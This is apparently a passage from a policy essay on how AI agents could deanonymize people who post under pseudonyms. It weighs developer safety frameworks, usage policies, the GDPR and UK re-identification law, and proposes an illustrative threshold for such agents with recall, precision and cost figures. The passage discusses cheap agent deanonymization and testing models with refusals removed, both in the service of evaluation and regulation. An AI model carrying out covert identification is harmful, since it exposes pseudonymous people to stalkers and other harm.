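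Such a test would be cheap. Lermen and colleagues spent less than $2,000 on all their experiments with the web-searching agent. Anthropic's report on Opus 5 already includes several tests of web research, such as BrowseComp, but presents them as measures of the model's usefulness. Reporting alone would not stop a company from releasing a model with an alarming score.

OpenAI could also make deanonymization a research category. These categories cover abilities that don't meet all five criteria but could still contribute to severe harm, and mass identification fits that description. For each category, OpenAI promises to develop threat models and better tests, and to share summaries of its findings where feasible. This work would address the two largest gaps in the evidence without requiring safeguards that nobody has designed yet.

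Another option is to rely on usage policies. After removing persuasion from its framework, OpenAI said it would handle the risk through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. A company could likewise ban covert identification and close the accounts of people who attempt it. This enforcement can stop repeat offenders, but it often comes after a stalker has already found the victim's address.

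### Data-protection law

European law regulates identification more directly. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about an identifiable person and exempts anonymous information. Whether someone is identifiable depends on all the "means reasonably likely to be used" to identify them, given the cost, the time required and the technology available. In *Breyer*, a 2016 case about internet addresses, the EU's Court of Justice held that a means isn't reasonably likely to be used if it is illegal or would take disproportionate effort.

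Under this test, practical obscurity can determine whether data is legally personal. Suppose greylag's hospital publishes staff interviews without names. If identifying her would take an investigator several weeks, the hospital might reasonably call the interviews anonymous. If an agent can do it for $4, they may be personal data, and the hospital would need a legal basis for publishing them. The same text can therefore become personal data as agents improve. Its status can also depend on who holds it. The Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 that pseudonymized data isn't necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. Cheap agents would leave fewer recipients without such means.

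The GDPR gives organizations a reason to test text before they release it, which a threshold for AI models would not do. It is less useful against an individual stalker, who might claim that a private search falls under its exemption for purely personal or household activities, though stalking itself may still be a crime. The GDPR is also hard to enforce across borders. In 2024 the Dutch data-protection authority fined the face-search company Clearview AI €30.5 million, and the company, which has no office in the EU, called the decision unlawful and unenforceable.

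The United Kingdom also makes it a crime to knowingly or recklessly re-identify de-identified personal data without the consent of the organization that de-identified it, subject to some defenses. The law could protect people in a published set of interviews, but probably not greylag's forum account, because she chose the pseudonym herself and no organization removed her name.

### What a usable threshold would specify

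"The model can deanonymize people" is too vague to serve as a threshold, since some models can already name some people. The following table illustrates a threshold for identifying people in bulk, using invented numbers that no developer or regulator has proposed.

| Element | Illustrative requirement |
|---|---|
| Target population | Consenting people who use a pseudonym for a sensitive subject and try to keep it separate from their name |
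| Starting information | One year of public posts |
| Share who can be found | One in ten |
| Recall | At least 25% of the findable people |
| Precision | At least 90% |
| Cost | No more than $100 per correct name |
| Baseline | At least twice as many correct names as a skilled person finds with the same search engine and two hours per account |
| Model tested | A version that doesn't refuse, with the best available tools |

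The share of people who can be found strongly affects the other numbers. Among 1,000 accounts, 100 would belong to findable people, and an agent that just met the recall requirement would name 25 of them correctly. At 90% precision, it could give fewer than three wrong names across all 1,000 accounts. If one of those wrong names was given for a findable person's account, the agent could wrongly name someone for only about 0.2% of the 900 other accounts. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 1,500 accounts of unfindable people, with no wrong names. Evaluators could create these accounts by writing posts for fictional people, since any real name the agent gave would then be wrong.

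The cost limit is also harder to meet than it looks. At $1 to $4 per profile, searching 1,000 accounts would cost $1,000 to $4,000, or $40 to $160 per correct name for an agent that barely met the recall requirement. That agent would cross the threshold only if it cost $2.50 or less per profile.

Nobody knows whether today's agents would cross this threshold. The agent in the Hacker News test met the recall and precision requirements, but the people in that test were much easier to find. A threshold for stalking would need different requirements, based on finding a person's address or routine rather than their name.
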